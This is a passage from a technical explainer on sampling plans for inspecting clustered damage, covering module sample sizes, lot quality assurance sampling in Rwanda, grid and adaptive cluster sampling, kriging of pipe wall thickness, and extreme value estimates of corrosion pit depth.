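The sample size depends on the shape of the distribution's lower tail. Take an acceptable defective share of 2%, a rejectable one of 5%, and a 3% risk of error at each. If outputs follow a normal distribution, the limit lies 2.054 standard deviations below the mean in the acceptable case and 1.645 in the rejectable one. The normal quantile for a 3% risk is 1.881, so

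n₁ = (2 × 1.881)² / (2.054 − 1.645)² ≈ 84.6

which rounds up to 85 modules. Real outputs are typically not normal, so Steland estimates the tail from production-line data, and this makes the sample size itself uncertain.

He measured that uncertainty by simulation, drawing 250 or 500 production measurements from each of four distributions, applying five ways of estimating the tail, and repeating each case 10,000 times. No method was best in every case. For normal outputs, 250 measurements and the risks above, the average first sample was between 79 and 91 modules, depending on the method, and the average second sample was between 18 and 27. When one module in ten came from a different population, the average first sample rose to roughly 275 to 320.

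Steland's conclusion that the second-stage plan can be estimated about as accurately as the first holds in absolute terms, where the second stage is even more accurate, but not relative to the size of the plan. With the best method for normal data, the standard deviation of the sample size was 28% of the average at the first stage and 47% at the second. A factory could easily end up with a second sample half or one and a half times the size it should be. The simulations also used only independent measurements, so they don't test the part of the proposal that deals with clustering.

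### Measuring neighbours on purpose

That part is spatial batch sampling. The inspector picks a module at random in the solar park and measures it together with b − 1 of its neighbours. Neighbouring modules share a mounting frame, wiring, an inverter and the local wind, and installers may have put them up in the order in which they left the factory. Steland's model for one measurement is

output = overall mean + batch effect + individual variation

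The batch effect is common to all modules in a batch, with variance σ_B², and individual variation has variance σ_ε². With r batches of b modules, the variance of the average output is

σ_B²/r + σ_ε²/(rb)

Only visiting more places shrinks the left-hand term, which is why extra neighbours, like extra prompts from one template, soon add little.

Suppose the total variance is 4, as in Steland's normal example, and a quarter of it comes from the batch effect. Steland's procedure rounds the sample up to a whole number of batches and then readjusts the threshold. With batches of four, the sample grows from 85 modules to 88, in 22 batches. The design effect is 1.75, so those 88 modules give as much information about the average as 50 chosen separately. If the inspector sized the plan for independent modules, each 3% risk rises to about 7%, and moving the threshold can lower one only by raising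 the other. Bringing both back to 3% takes 38 batches, or 152 modules.

In return, sampling several modules from one place lets the inspector see whether the damage is local, as checking whole blocks of parts does. Four weak modules on one frame suggest a fault in the frame, the wiring or the inverter, and Steland recommends batches in field studies for this reason. Batches also make it possible to separate batch effects from individual variation, which requires at least two modules from some places, however much data is collected.

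Chipmakers can use a chip's neighbours to judge its reliability even after it has passed its own test. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* reports that, in a check of 77,000 IBM microprocessors, chips that passed on the wafer but came from regions with many faulty chips failed early in life more often than chips from cleaner regions. A manufacturer can therefore grade the reliability of good chips by counting their bad neighbours. A sample of isolated chips would lack that information.

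### A broken promise in Rwanda

Health programmes have worked out in some detail how ignoring clustering affects sampling plans. In southern Kayonza, Rwanda, community health workers each keep records on 40 to 60 households. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* describes a check on whether those records give the right number of young children. A supervisor wants to classify an area of about 1,000 households as having good records (at most 5% wrong) or bad ones (at least 25% wrong), with at most a 10% chance of misclassifying either kind of area.

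For a simple random sample the answer is 20 households, with the area failing if three or more records are wrong. A bad area then passes 9.1% of the time and a good one fails 7.5% of the time. But those 20 households may be spread over many villages, so it is tempting to visit four workers and check five households from each. Simulations show what happens to the same 20-household plan:

| Correlation within a worker's records | Bad area passes | Good area fails |
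|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.2 | 17.3% | 12.7% |

The redesign uses the beta-binomial model to find the smallest sample that keeps both risks below 10%. At a correlation of 0.1, sampling four workers requires nine households from each, with failure at five errors. Sampling three workers requires 15 households from each, and sampling two would require 68, which is more than a worker has. At a correlation of 0.2, two or three workers are too few no matter how many households are sampled, because the minimum number of workers is the correlation multiplied by the simple random sample size, or 0.2 × 20 = 4. Even sampling four workers would require 40 households from each.

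A larger sample can still cost less if it involves fewer workers. If each worker visited costs $500 and each household costs $10, a plan with three workers and 45 households in total costs $1,950, while sampling one household from each of 20 workers costs $10,200. If those costs are $300 and $50, the cheapest designs use four or five workers and cost $3,000, compared with $7,000 for the 20-worker plan.

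### Estimating the clustering first

All these plans need a value for the clustering parameter before inspection starts: α for the wafers, σ_B² for the solar park, and the intraclass correlation for the health workers. A wrong guess matters most when there are few groups. If the true correlation in Rwanda is 0.2 but the designer assumed 0.1, the plan with four workers and 36 households passes a bad area 13.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a plan with nine workers and 27 households.

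*The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* uses 0.1 in its main example. The closest published figures it cites are 0.28 for the quality of nurses' communication and a median of 0.2 for quality of care in health facilities. Neither concerns record-keeping, but both suggest 0.1 could be too low.

A small first survey doesn't reliably estimate the correlation. In simulations with four workers, five households per worker, 5% of records wrong and a true correlation of 0.2, nearly half the surveys found no errors and so gave no estimate. Estimates from the rest averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A follow-up survey designed using that average would be too small. The bias can also be upward, as with nine workers and three households per worker, where a true correlation of 0.01 produced an average estimate of 0.10.

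Estimates of α are just as fragile. Bogdanov and colleagues estimate it by dividing the squared mean by the difference between the variance and the mean. If samples from five wafers contain 0, 0, 1, 2 and 12 defects, α is 0.39. If the last wafer had contained 3 defects instead of 12, α would be 2.9. For a one-wafer sample expected to contain three defects, the chance of finding none is 43% if α is 0.39 and 13% if α is 2.9.

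An inspector with no good estimate of the correlation can assume it is high and visit more groups, which takes more travel. The plan that samples one household from each of 20 workers keeps both risks below 10% whatever the correlation is. But with only one household per worker, the supervisor cannot use the results to estimate the correlation and plan a cheaper survey next time.

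## Choosing inspection locations to find concentrated damage

The health workers plan how many groups to visit and choose the groups at random. An engineer looking for corrosion in a pipe or a tank floor usually has a map of the surface and can choose where to take each reading, but measuring the whole surface takes too long. *Gaussian Mixture Marginal Distributions for Modelling Remaining Pipe Wall Thickness* (2019) describes a magnetic gauge that takes an hour and a half to scan 20 metres of water main completely, so a kilometre would take 75 hours.

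Suppose a tank floor measures 10 metres by 10 metres and has one round patch of corrosion, and the budget allows 100 readings. The inspector could scatter the readings at random, lay them out on a grid, take one at a random point in each square metre, or use the early readings to choose where to take the later ones.

### Square grids and random points

On a square grid with spacing G, here one metre, a reading lands in a patch of radius r whenever the patch's centre is within r of a grid point. So draw a circle of radius r around every grid point. If the patch is equally likely to be centred anywhere, the chance of finding it is the share of the floor inside the circles. (Choosing the grid's starting point at random has the same effect, wherever the patch is.) Sego and Wilson (2007), in *Accounting for False Negatives in Hotspot Detection*, explain this argument, which Singer and Wickman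 used in 1969 to calculate the chance of hitting elliptical patches. Each grid square contains a quarter of four circles, one at each corner, and up to r = G/2 the circles don't overlap. The chance is therefore

πr²/G²

A single random point lands in the patch with probability πr²/A, where A is the area of the floor, if we ignore patches cut off by the edge. With A/G² points, the chance that at least one lands in it is

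1 − (1 − πr²/A)^(A/G²) ≈ 1 − exp(−πr²/G²)

For a patch of radius 50 cm, r = G/2 and πr²/G² is 0.785. The grid finds the patch 79% of the time and random points find it 54% of the time. Both designs put 0.785 readings in the patch on average, but random points sometimes put two or more there, while the grid never does. The extra readings don't help if the aim is only to find the patch.

For larger patches the circles overlap, and the chance becomes

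[πr² − 4r² arccos(G/2r) + G√(4r² − G²)] / G²

The grid is certain to find the patch once r reaches G/√2 (71 cm here), when the four circles meet in the middle of the square. Random points still miss a patch of that size about a fifth of the time. A grid of equilateral triangles with the same number of readings does slightly better than the square grid, guaranteeing a hit from r = 0.62G.

All this assumes that a reading inside the patch always detects it. Sego and Wilson drop that assumption. If a reading misses with probability η, and the misses are independent, a patch that contains k readings escapes with probability η^k, so they work out how much of the square lies inside one circle, two circles and so on. With a 20% chance of a miss per reading, the results are:

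| Patch radius and quality of readings | Square grid | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| G/2, perfect readings | 79% | 54% |
| G/2, one reading in five misses | 63% | 47% |
| G/√2, perfect readings | 100% | 79% |
| G/√2, one reading in five misses | 89% | 72% |

The grid still performs better, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the larger patch, because about 43% of the patch's possible positions contain only one reading, which can fail. A closer grid makes up for poor instruments by taking more readings inside the patch. Sego and Wilson calculated that a square grid spaced at half the patch's radius finds the patch 99.98% of the time, even when each reading inside it has a 50% chance of failing.

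### Damage that lines up with the grid

The American standards body ASTM publishes a procedure for searching contaminated ground this way, the *Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns*. It lists the assumed size and shape of the patch as its primary limitation. The shape can matter a great deal. Suppose the damage on the tank floor is a groove 5 metres long and 20 cm wide, running parallel to the rows of the grid. The grid finds the groove only 20% of the time, when a row of readings falls inside it, and then five readings hit. Random points find the same groove 63% of the time.

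Damage that repeats at the grid's own spacing is worse still. Take a 600-metre pipe that rests on a support every 6 metres and has corroded along 30 cm at each one. If the inspector takes a reading every 6 metres, all 100 readings fall at the same distance from a support. Either every reading finds corrosion or none does, and with a random starting point the chance of finding any is 30 cm in 6 metres, or 5%. The readings form a single block with an intraclass correlation of 1, so the 100 of them are worth one. Welds, pipe joints and the frames of a ship also repeat at fixed distances. (Checks at regular times can fall into step with a fault in the same way.)

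Stratified sampling avoids this. If the inspector divides the pipe into 6-metre stretches and takes one reading at a random place in each, the chance of finding the corrosion rises to 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. On the tank floor, one random reading per square metre finds the groove about two-thirds of the time. Stratified sampling does worse than the grid on round patches, because readings in neighbouring squares can land close together or leave a gap. It finds a patch of radius G/2 about 64% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with 79% for the grid and 54% for random points.

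A similar compromise is to choose points at random but reject any that fall too close to one already chosen. Software testers apply a related rule, called adaptive random testing, to program inputs. Watson simulated spread-out samples of this kind for household surveys and found that they usually gave a larger effective sample size than simple random samples, with little benefit where neighbours were only weakly alike or the likeness faded over a short distance. By his approximations, in the example where 20 spread-out households count as 10.8 independent ones, 20 chosen by simple random sampling would count as about 9.9. This is a modest gain in the precision of an average. The geometry above suggests that spreading the readings out can matter much more for finding a patch.

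Practical inspection plans often take closely spaced readings at widely spaced locations. *ACES* (2024), a design for a remotely operated robot that inspects pipes from the inside, calls for about 150 readings around three circles within a 20 cm section of pipe, then another set about a metre further on. This plan covers each section very well, but a corroded area half a metre long could lie entirely between two sections, and more readings within them would not find it.

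### Adaptive cluster sampling

A surveyor who finds a rare bird usually wants to check the neighbouring sites next. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989; journal version 1990) describes a sampling design that does this and still gives valid estimates. The inspector draws a simple random sample and adds the neighbours of any unit that meets a trigger condition. If any of those neighbours meet the condition, the inspector adds their neighbours too, and continues until no newly added unit meets it.

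Here is a steel plate divided into 25 squares, with the number of corrosion pits in each:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the trigger is one or more pits, and neighbours are squares that share a side. The inspector starts with five random squares: A2, B5, C1, E5 and D4. Only D4 has pits, so the inspector adds its neighbours D3, D5, C4 and E4. D3 also has pits, so the inspector adds D2, C3 and E3. E3 has pits too, so the inspector adds E2. E2 is clean, and the inspection stops at 13 squares.

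D3, D4 and E3 form what Thompson calls a network, because starting from any one of them leads to all three. The six clean squares around them are edge units. They were sampled because they border damaged squares, but starting from one of them would not have added any other squares to the sample. For estimation, a clean square counts as a network of one.

The average over all 13 squares is 0.92 pits, while the true average for the plate is 0.48. Part of the error is the luck of the draw, but part is bias. Over all 53,130 possible starting samples, this kind of average comes to 0.52, because a sample that hits damage goes on to collect more of it. Thompson's remedy is to go back to the five starting squares, replace each one's count with the mean of its network, and average those:

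(4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.8

This estimate is still too high, but the estimates average exactly 0.48 over all possible starting samples. To see why, suppose a network has m squares. On average, n₁m/N of the n₁ starting draws land in it, and each draw contributes the network's total divided by m. The m cancels, so every pit counts equally, whatever the size of its network. The extra squares also make the estimate vary less. Without them, a start at D4 would have given 1.2 and a start at E3 only 0.4, but with the network mean, both give 0.8.

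Thompson also gives an estimator that divides each network's total by the chance that the starting sample touches it. He calculated the variance of both estimators on maps of 400 squares, and compared it with that of a simple random sample as large as the adaptive one is on average. With ten starting squares, the ratios were:

| Map | Average final sample | Variance ratio, network means | Variance ratio, weighted totals |
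|---|---|---|---|
| Objects around five centres, counted | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Objects around two centres, tightly packed, counted | 12.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Objects around five centres, recorded only as present or absent | 18.3 | 1.87 | 1.72 |

Adaptive sampling is nearly three times as efficient on the tightly packed map, where only nine squares in 400 hold anything. Its advantage comes from differences within networks, such as a square with 82 objects next to a square with one. Pass-or-fail inspection removes these differences because every square in a network scores 1. The network mean is therefore always 1, and inspecting more of the network costs money without changing the estimate. On the present-or-absent map, the weighted estimator is more efficient than simple random sampling only when the inspector begins with about 50 squares or more.

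These comparisons all concern estimating an average. The added squares don't help the inspector find damage in the first place, because they are added only after some has been found. On the steel plate, the five starting squares miss the pits 49.6% of the time. The adaptive inspection uses 8.4 squares on average, but eight squares drawn at random would miss the pits only 30% of the time. On the tightly packed map, ten starting squares miss both clusters 79% of the time, and the inspector then reports zero, with nothing to prompt a second look.

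The crew also can't know in advance how many squares it will have to inspect. Thompson's paper illustrates the method with a survey that starts with ten squares and ends with 45, although the average final number for that map is 18. If the crew runs out of time halfway around a cluster, it doesn't know how large the network is and can't calculate the network's mean.

The design suits an inspector who needs to know the amount and extent of the damage, perhaps to plan repairs. It helps if neighbouring squares are cheap to inspect once the crew is on the spot, as Thompson notes they often are. The starting sample is the weak point, but an inspector can spread it out. *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) describes a version that begins with a stratified sample and adds neighbours in the same way.

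### Inspecting where damage is likely

None of these designs uses knowledge of how the damage arises, though engineers usually have some. *ACES* takes separate readings at the elbows of a pipe because erosion, cracks and creep are most likely there and at the joints. According to Zhang and Cegla, researchers at Imperial College London, operators can rarely inspect a large plant completely, and they typically rank areas by risk and concentrate on those where corrosion is most likely or would do the most harm.

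When the ranking is right, inspectors are much more likely to find the damage. Suppose a plant has 1,000 places to inspect, 100 of them elbows, and a budget for 50 readings. Ten places have corroded, eight of them elbows. Fifty readings at random places across the plant would miss all ten about 60% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the readings were taken at randomly chosen elbows.

Now suppose that the corrosion comes from a cause nobody considered, such as water trapped under the insulation of straight pipe. An elbows-only plan misses it every time, and ten years of clean reports from the elbows would say nothing about it. The inspector can guard against this by moving some readings to random places on the straight runs:

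| Plan for 50 readings | Miss probability: 8 elbows and 2 straight places corroded | Miss probability: 10 straight places corroded | Miss probability: 100 straight places corroded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at elbows | 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 at elbows, 10 at random on straight runs | 1.3% | 89% | 31% |
| All at random | 60% | 60% | 0.4% |

If the engineers were right about the elbows, moving ten readings to random points on the straight pipe barely weakens the inspection. Those ten readings will probably reveal an unexpected problem that affects a ninth of the straight pipe, but will probably miss one that affects a ninetieth. An operator who worries about small unforeseen patches needs to take a much larger share of the readings at random or use a different method, such as a quick scan of the whole surface.

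The random readings also test the ranking. Readings taken only at elbows can't show whether elbows corrode more than straight pipe. If corrosion appears nearly as often in the random readings as in the elbow readings, the ranking is wrong and the plan should change.

*Detecting Hot Spots*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's guidance on contaminated land, recommends first sampling the places most likely to be contaminated, then setting up a systematic grid if those places are clean. In a plant, it makes sense to keep some undirected readings even when the most likely places are corroded, because finding the expected damage doesn't rule out damage from another cause.

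### Sensors that move

Corrosion also changes over time, so inspectors have to choose between scanning a large area every few years, often during a shutdown, and installing permanent sensors that take frequent readings at a few fixed points. A fixed sensor gives a precise history of one spot, but this history is of little use if the wall is thinning fastest two metres away.

Zhang and Cegla simulated a combination of the two, in which a partial scan locates the thin areas and the operator then moves the sensors there. They generated many corroded surfaces, modelled the errors of ultrasonic thickness readings, and imitated the gaps in real inspection data. They measured how often each strategy failed to track the minimum remaining wall thickness within a set tolerance. The combined strategy was substantially more reliable in their scenario, even with fewer sensors per location, limited coverage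 and longer intervals between inspections. They do not quantify the improvement in their summary for corrosion engineers.

The result is plausible because it applies Thompson's principle of looking next where the first look found something. But it comes from a simulation of one scenario, and how well it applies in practice depends on how closely the modelled corrosion resembles real corrosion. In an earlier conference abstract, Zhang and Cegla (*A framework for assessment of mixed ultrasonic inspection and monitoring approaches*) wrote that the approach needed thorough validation, and they still list field studies among the priorities.

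Robots could take over moving the sensors from place to place. *Autonomous ultrasonic inspection using bayesian optimisation and robust outlier analysis* (Fuentes, Gardner and Mineo, 2020) treats the collection of ultrasonic readings as an optimisation problem that the robot solves as it inspects. *Distributed Surface Inspection via Operational Modal Analysis by a Swarm* (Siemensma, de Boer and Haghighat, 2025) simulates five small wheeled robots on a vibrating steel plate one metre square. Each robot stops for 15 seconds to record the vibration, shares the result with the others, and drives to the nearby place where the swarm's estimate is least certain. When no uncertain places remain, the robots interpolate between their readings and look for areas where the plate bends differently from an undamaged one.

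The uncertainty in their formula depends only on where the robots have measured, not on what they found, so the method only resembles adaptive sampling. Crossing a damaged area does not make a robot more likely to stay there. The swarm's rule works more like a flexible grid that fills gaps in coverage, and it shares some of a grid's strengths in finding an isolated patch. Even full coverage can miss damage, because each pattern of vibration leaves some lines on the plate almost still, and the method detects damage poorly where the plate barely moves.

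## Estimating damage in the areas nobody inspected

The swarm's robots interpolate between their readings to estimate the rest of the plate, and an engineer does the same when drawing a corrosion map from a few hundred spots. Interpolation works only if the wall at one spot resembles the wall nearby, and only out to a distance that someone has to estimate.

The usual description of such a wall is a random field: a random value, here the remaining thickness, at every point of the surface, plus a rule for how the values at different points vary together. In the simplest version the mean and variance are the same everywhere, and the correlation between two points depends only on the distance h between them. A common choice for that correlation is

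exp(−h/θ)

where θ is the correlation length. Points θ apart have a correlation of 0.37, and points 3θ apart have one of only 0.05.

Correlation lengths vary widely. *Probabilistic characterization of uncertainties and spatial variability of material properties* (Tran, Schoefs and colleagues, 2013) shows data on how easily chloride, which makes reinforcing steel rust, moves through concrete. The correlation falls to 0.4 at about 3 metres, so θ is roughly 3.3 metres. *Application of Extreme Value Analysis to Corrosion Mapping Data* (Schneider, 2009) reports a correlation of about 0.6 at 40 mm in one direction and 160 mm in the other on the most corroded part of an oil platform's main pipe. The shape of the correlation curve also matters. *Extreme value analysis of ultrasonic thickness measurements* (Benstock, 2016) simulates rough surfaces whose correlation is almost zero at two correlation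 lengths, where the exponential formula gives 0.14.

### Predicting one spot from its neighbours

Kriging estimates the value at an unmeasured point by starting from the mean and adding a weighted sum of the nearby readings' differences from that mean. Each reading's weight depends on how closely it correlates with the value at that point and with the other readings.

Take a pipe with a mean thickness of 10 mm, a standard deviation of 1 mm and a θ of 1 metre. The inspector wants the thickness at one unmeasured spot and has three readings along the same line:

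- A, half a metre to the left, is 8 mm.
- B, 1 metre to the right, is 9 mm.
- C, 2 metres to the right, is 11 mm.

A and B are 1.5 metres apart, so their correlation is exp(−1.5), or 0.223, and the other pairs work the same way. Each reading gives one equation, with its correlation to the target on the right:

w_A + 0.223 w_B + 0.082 w_C = 0.607

0.223 w_A + w_B + 0.368 w_C = 0.368

0.082 w_A + 0.368 w_B + w_C = 0.135

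The solution is w_A = 0.552, w_B = 0.245 and w_C = 0. The prediction is therefore

10 + 0.552 × (−2) + 0.245 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = 8.65 mm

C gets no weight because B lies between it and the target. This happens only with the exponential formula on a line; on a surface, or with another formula, C would usually get a small weight. The standard deviation of the error is √(1 − 0.552 × 0.607 − 0.245 × 0.368), or 0.76 mm, so the three readings remove only about a quarter of the original uncertainty. This figure depends on the locations of the readings, not their values, so it would be the same if A had been 12 mm.

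With a single reading of 8 mm, the prediction loses value quickly as the target moves away:

| Distance from the reading | Weight | Predicted thickness | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.90 | 8.19 mm | 0.43 mm |
| 0.5 m | 0.61 | 8.79 mm | 0.80 mm |
| 1 m | 0.37 | 9.26 mm | 0.93 mm |
| 2 m | 0.14 | 9.73 mm | 0.99 mm |
| 3 m | 0.05 | 9.90 mm | 1.00 mm |

A single reading reduces the uncertainty one correlation length away by only 7%. Farther out, kriging returns roughly the mean. A kriged map can therefore look reassuringly average where nobody took a reading, so readers need a map of the errors beside it.

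### Evidence that corrosion clusters

In *Quantitative Characterization of the Spatial Distribution of Corrosion Pits*, Abass, Wada and colleagues (2020) sprayed polished carbon steel with salt mist, mapped the pits in a 10 mm square, and measured the distance from each pit to its nearest neighbour. If pits fall at random with density ρ, the average distance should be 1/(2√ρ). At 100 pits per square centimetre, it should be about 0.5 mm. The ratio of the observed average to the expected one, Q, is 1 for a random pattern and lower for a clustered one.

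Q was 0.74 after half an hour, 0.81 after two hours, 0.82 after four and 0.87 after six. The distances also varied about twice as much as they would in a random pattern, which suggests clusters on top of a scattered background. In a separate specimen, measured before any corrosion, Q was 0.77 for the inclusions, the specks of impurity where pits tend to start. Of those inclusions, 79% belonged to clusters, and many clusters ran in lines along the direction in which the mill had rolled the steel.

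The pits began in clusters because the inclusions were already clustered. The pattern became more random as neighbouring pits merged, but it was still clustered at six hours. When two close pits merge, a larger pit replaces them and the short distance between them disappears from the data, so Q can rise without the damage spreading out. The trend is based on one specimen for each exposure time, so differences between specimens could account for some of it.

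Abass and colleagues describe different patterns in other metals. In an experiment on stainless steel, the inclusions lay at random but the pits clustered, perhaps because one pit makes others nearby more likely. In another, on an aluminium alloy, the pits ended up regularly spaced. All these patterns are on a much finer scale than most inspections. For an inspector with a probe several centimetres wide, the clusters that matter come from standing water, heat and the layout of the plant. Schneider found heavier corrosion at the bottom of low-lying horizontal pipes and had to divide the main pipe into nine regions with different thickness distributions.

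Kim and Straub, in *Reliability Analysis and Updating of Inspected Ship Structures*, examined what an engineer gains by allowing for this kind of clustering. They modelled a slice through a tanker as 1,200 pieces of steel, and made the correlation between two pieces depend on how much of the structure they share:

| What two pieces share | Correlation, weak dependence | Correlation, strong dependence |
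|---|---|---|
| The same frame only | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| The same cell of the frame | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| The same structural element | 0.53 | 0.70 |

They then simulated thickness readings on six pieces in years 5, 15 and 25, and recalculated the chance that the hull would fail in bending. When they treated the pieces as independent, the readings didn't change that chance, just as a sample from a binomial lot gives no information about the rest of the lot. The later inspections clearly changed it under either kind of dependence. By the kriging formula, a perfect reading of one piece cuts the uncertainty about its neighbour by 29% if the correlation between them is 0.70, but by only 0.5% if it is 0.10.

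The readings came from Kim and Straub's own strong-dependence model, so they aren't evidence that real ships corrode in clusters. Kim and Straub do show that how much we learn from six readings depends on correlations that someone must estimate from real ships.

Real fleets often have too few inspections for that. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (Truong-Ba, Cholette and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the paint on a recently commissioned fleet. It treats the defect rates of similar compartments as draws from one common distribution. The estimate for a compartment with little data can then use data from the others, without assuming that all of them are identical.

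### Rebuilding a pipe from half its readings

In *Towards Optimized and Reconstructable Sampling Inspection of Pipe Integrity*, Shi and Valls Miro gave kriging a fairly severe test on a water main in Sydney. They had complete laser scans of 12 segments from a 1.5 km cast-iron pipe, and averaged each scan over 50 mm squares to imitate a real sensor, which gave 656 readings per segment. In each round they fitted a model to four segments, hid some of the other eight segments' readings, and reconstructed them.

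The share of readings they needed depended on the question. With 10%, different samples from the same segment looked as if they came from the same thickness distribution, although this means only that a statistical test found no difference. To keep the error in the minimum thickness below 3 mm in the worst case, they needed at least 50%. Which 50% also mattered:

| Pattern, each with half the readings | Worst error in minimum thickness | Worst error in length of largest thin patch | Worst root-mean-square error |
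|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 mm | 520 mm | 1.1 mm |
| B | 2.4 mm | 97 mm | 1.0 mm |
| C | 2.4 mm | 60 mm | 0.9 mm |

Pattern A has fewer readings around the circumference, where thickness changes faster than it does along the pipe. Its root-mean-square error is only slightly higher than that of the other patterns, but its estimate of the length of a thin patch was off by half a metre. Root-mean-square error is averaged over hundreds of mostly healthy squares, so a mistake about the one place where the pipe might fail barely changes it.

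The Sydney method starts with a few densely scanned segments because the correlation has to come from somewhere. Tran and colleagues reduce this first step to a single line of readings. Their scheme has two stages:

1. Take closely spaced readings along one beam and estimate θ from them. They use a spacing of 0.7θ, where neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, so the inspector needs a rough guess at θ to begin with.
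2. On the remaining beams, space the readings far enough apart to be nearly independent. To bring the correlation down to a chosen value c, the distance is −θ ln(c). For c = 0.3 this is 1.2θ.

They tried the scheme on a simulated material with a θ of 1 metre, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. After 38 readings, the average estimate of θ was within 0.1 metres of the true value, but individual estimates still had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 metres after 100 readings. Errors of this size do little harm in the second stage. If θ is really 1.3 metres, readings 1.2 metres apart have a correlation of 0.40, instead of the 0.30 they would have if θ were 1 metre. Tran and colleagues found that precision drops markedly only when the correlation is above 0.4.

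Their sample size is harder to accept. They report that 40 readings, ten on each of four beams, give a 95% chance of estimating the mean to within 5% and the standard deviation to within 20%. But their own formula for independent readings requires 1.96² × 20²/5², or about 62, for the mean alone, and positively correlated readings require at least as many.

Wide spacing is efficient for estimating the mean and spread because each reading adds new information, but for the same reason it is poor for estimating values between readings. With readings 1.2θ apart, the uncertainty halfway between two of them is still 73% of what it would be with no readings.

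### The deepest pit

A pipe leaks where its deepest pit goes through the wall, and neither the average thickness nor a kriged map is a good guide to that depth. Engineers estimate it with extreme value theory instead. They divide the inspected surface into blocks, record the deepest pit in each, and fit a distribution to these maxima. For large enough blocks, the maxima approximately follow a generalised extreme value distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual depths (within broad limits). Its simplest form, the Gumbel distribution, gives the chance that the deepest pit in a block is no deeper than z:

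G(z) = exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ))

where μ sets the typical depth and σ the spread. If the uninspected area contains M such blocks and their maxima are independent, the chance that none of them has a pit deeper than z is G(z) multiplied by itself M times:

G(z)^M = exp(−exp(−(z − μ − σ ln M)/σ))

This is the same distribution with μ increased by σ ln M. Each tenfold increase in area therefore adds 2.3σ to the typical depth of the deepest pit.

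Glegola (2007), in *Extreme Value Analysis of Corrosion Data*, applied the general version to a buried pipe 300 metres long with a wall 19 mm thick. A crew had excavated and scanned 13.5 metres of it, and the deepest loss they found was 1.45 mm. The unexcavated part contained about 2,470 blocks. Glegola estimated that, on average, one of these blocks would have lost more than 1.81 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.55 to 2.53 mm.

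If one block on average exceeds 1.81 mm, there is about a 63% chance that at least one does, even if the fitted distribution is exactly right, so 1.81 mm should not be read as a safe limit.

The fit is also uncertain at the greatest depths. The general distribution has a third parameter, the shape, and a negative shape implies a maximum depth. Glegola's estimate of the shape was slightly negative, which put the maximum at 2.97 mm, but the confidence interval for that maximum reached 6.3 mm. The data were also compatible with a shape of zero, which implies no maximum. Setting the shape to zero and keeping the other two parameters fixed raises the 1.81 mm to 2.18 mm.

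### How clustering affects the extremes

Suppose an uninspected area has 1,000 spots, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerously deep pit. If the spots are independent, the chance of at least one such pit is 63%. If deep pits come in groups of five on average, the expected number of pits is still one, but the expected number of groups is only 0.2, so the chance of at least one pit falls to about 18%.

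The extremal index expresses this effect. It is the number of clusters divided by the number of readings above a high threshold, or one over the average cluster size, so here it is 0.2. If F(z) is the chance that one reading is no deeper than z, and k is the extremal index, the chance that none of N readings is deeper than z is roughly

F(z)^(kN)

The maximum of a set of clustered readings is similar to the maximum of fewer independent readings. So if the distribution of depths is known and high depths tend to occur together, assuming independence overestimates the depth of the deepest pit, which is a conservative error. But the same assumption can underestimate risk when failure depends on total loss. A hull's resistance to bending, for example, depends on the steel left in the whole section. If the losses in 100 plates have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their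 total is 3.3 times what it would be if they were independent.

In practice the distribution is never known, and clustering makes it harder to estimate. Glegola compared three ways of estimating it, using the buried pipe and a simulated surface with correlated depths. Block maxima need no correction for clustering, because each block's maximum already reflects the clustering within it, but fitting a distribution to every reading above a threshold does. On the simulated surface, 197 readings exceeded the threshold. The extremal index was 0.54, which implies 107 clusters, but Glegola used the 121 found by a clustering algorithm because that number fitted better. Glegola could not estimate the index for the buried pipe because the pipe was too uneven, but the algorithm found 105 clusters there.

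| Data used in the fit | Simulated surface, estimate and 95% interval | Buried pipe, estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest reading in each block | 16.8 mm (14.1–23.9) | 1.81 mm (1.55–2.53) |
| Every reading above the threshold | 18.6 mm (15.0–30.9) | 1.89 mm (1.58–2.86) |
| Deepest reading in each cluster | 16.9 mm (14.2–27.0) | 1.82 mm (1.51–3.25) |

In both cases, ignoring the clusters gave a greater estimated depth. On the buried pipe it also gave a narrower interval, because the fit counted neighbouring readings from one patch as separate evidence. With one reading per cluster, the upper limit rises from 2.86 to 3.25 mm. On the simulated surface, keeping one reading per cluster narrowed the interval instead, because removing the neighbours also changed the estimated shape. Glegola argues for separating the clusters because doing so brings the two methods into agreement.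 That agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, but both methods use the same 13.5 metres of pipe and could both be wrong in the same way.

### When the uninspected part is different

Choosing the block size involves a compromise. Small blocks give many maxima, but neighbouring ones may be correlated, and many will come from nearly sound metal. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) deals with heat exchangers, where each tube is a block and the deepest pit in a tube is often too shallow to count as extreme. The proposed fit uses the depth of a maximum only if it exceeds a threshold. Larger blocks avoid both problems but give fewer maxima. In Benstock's simulations, the confidence intervals started widening once the extrapolation went beyond the inspected area, at a rate determined by the number of maxima.

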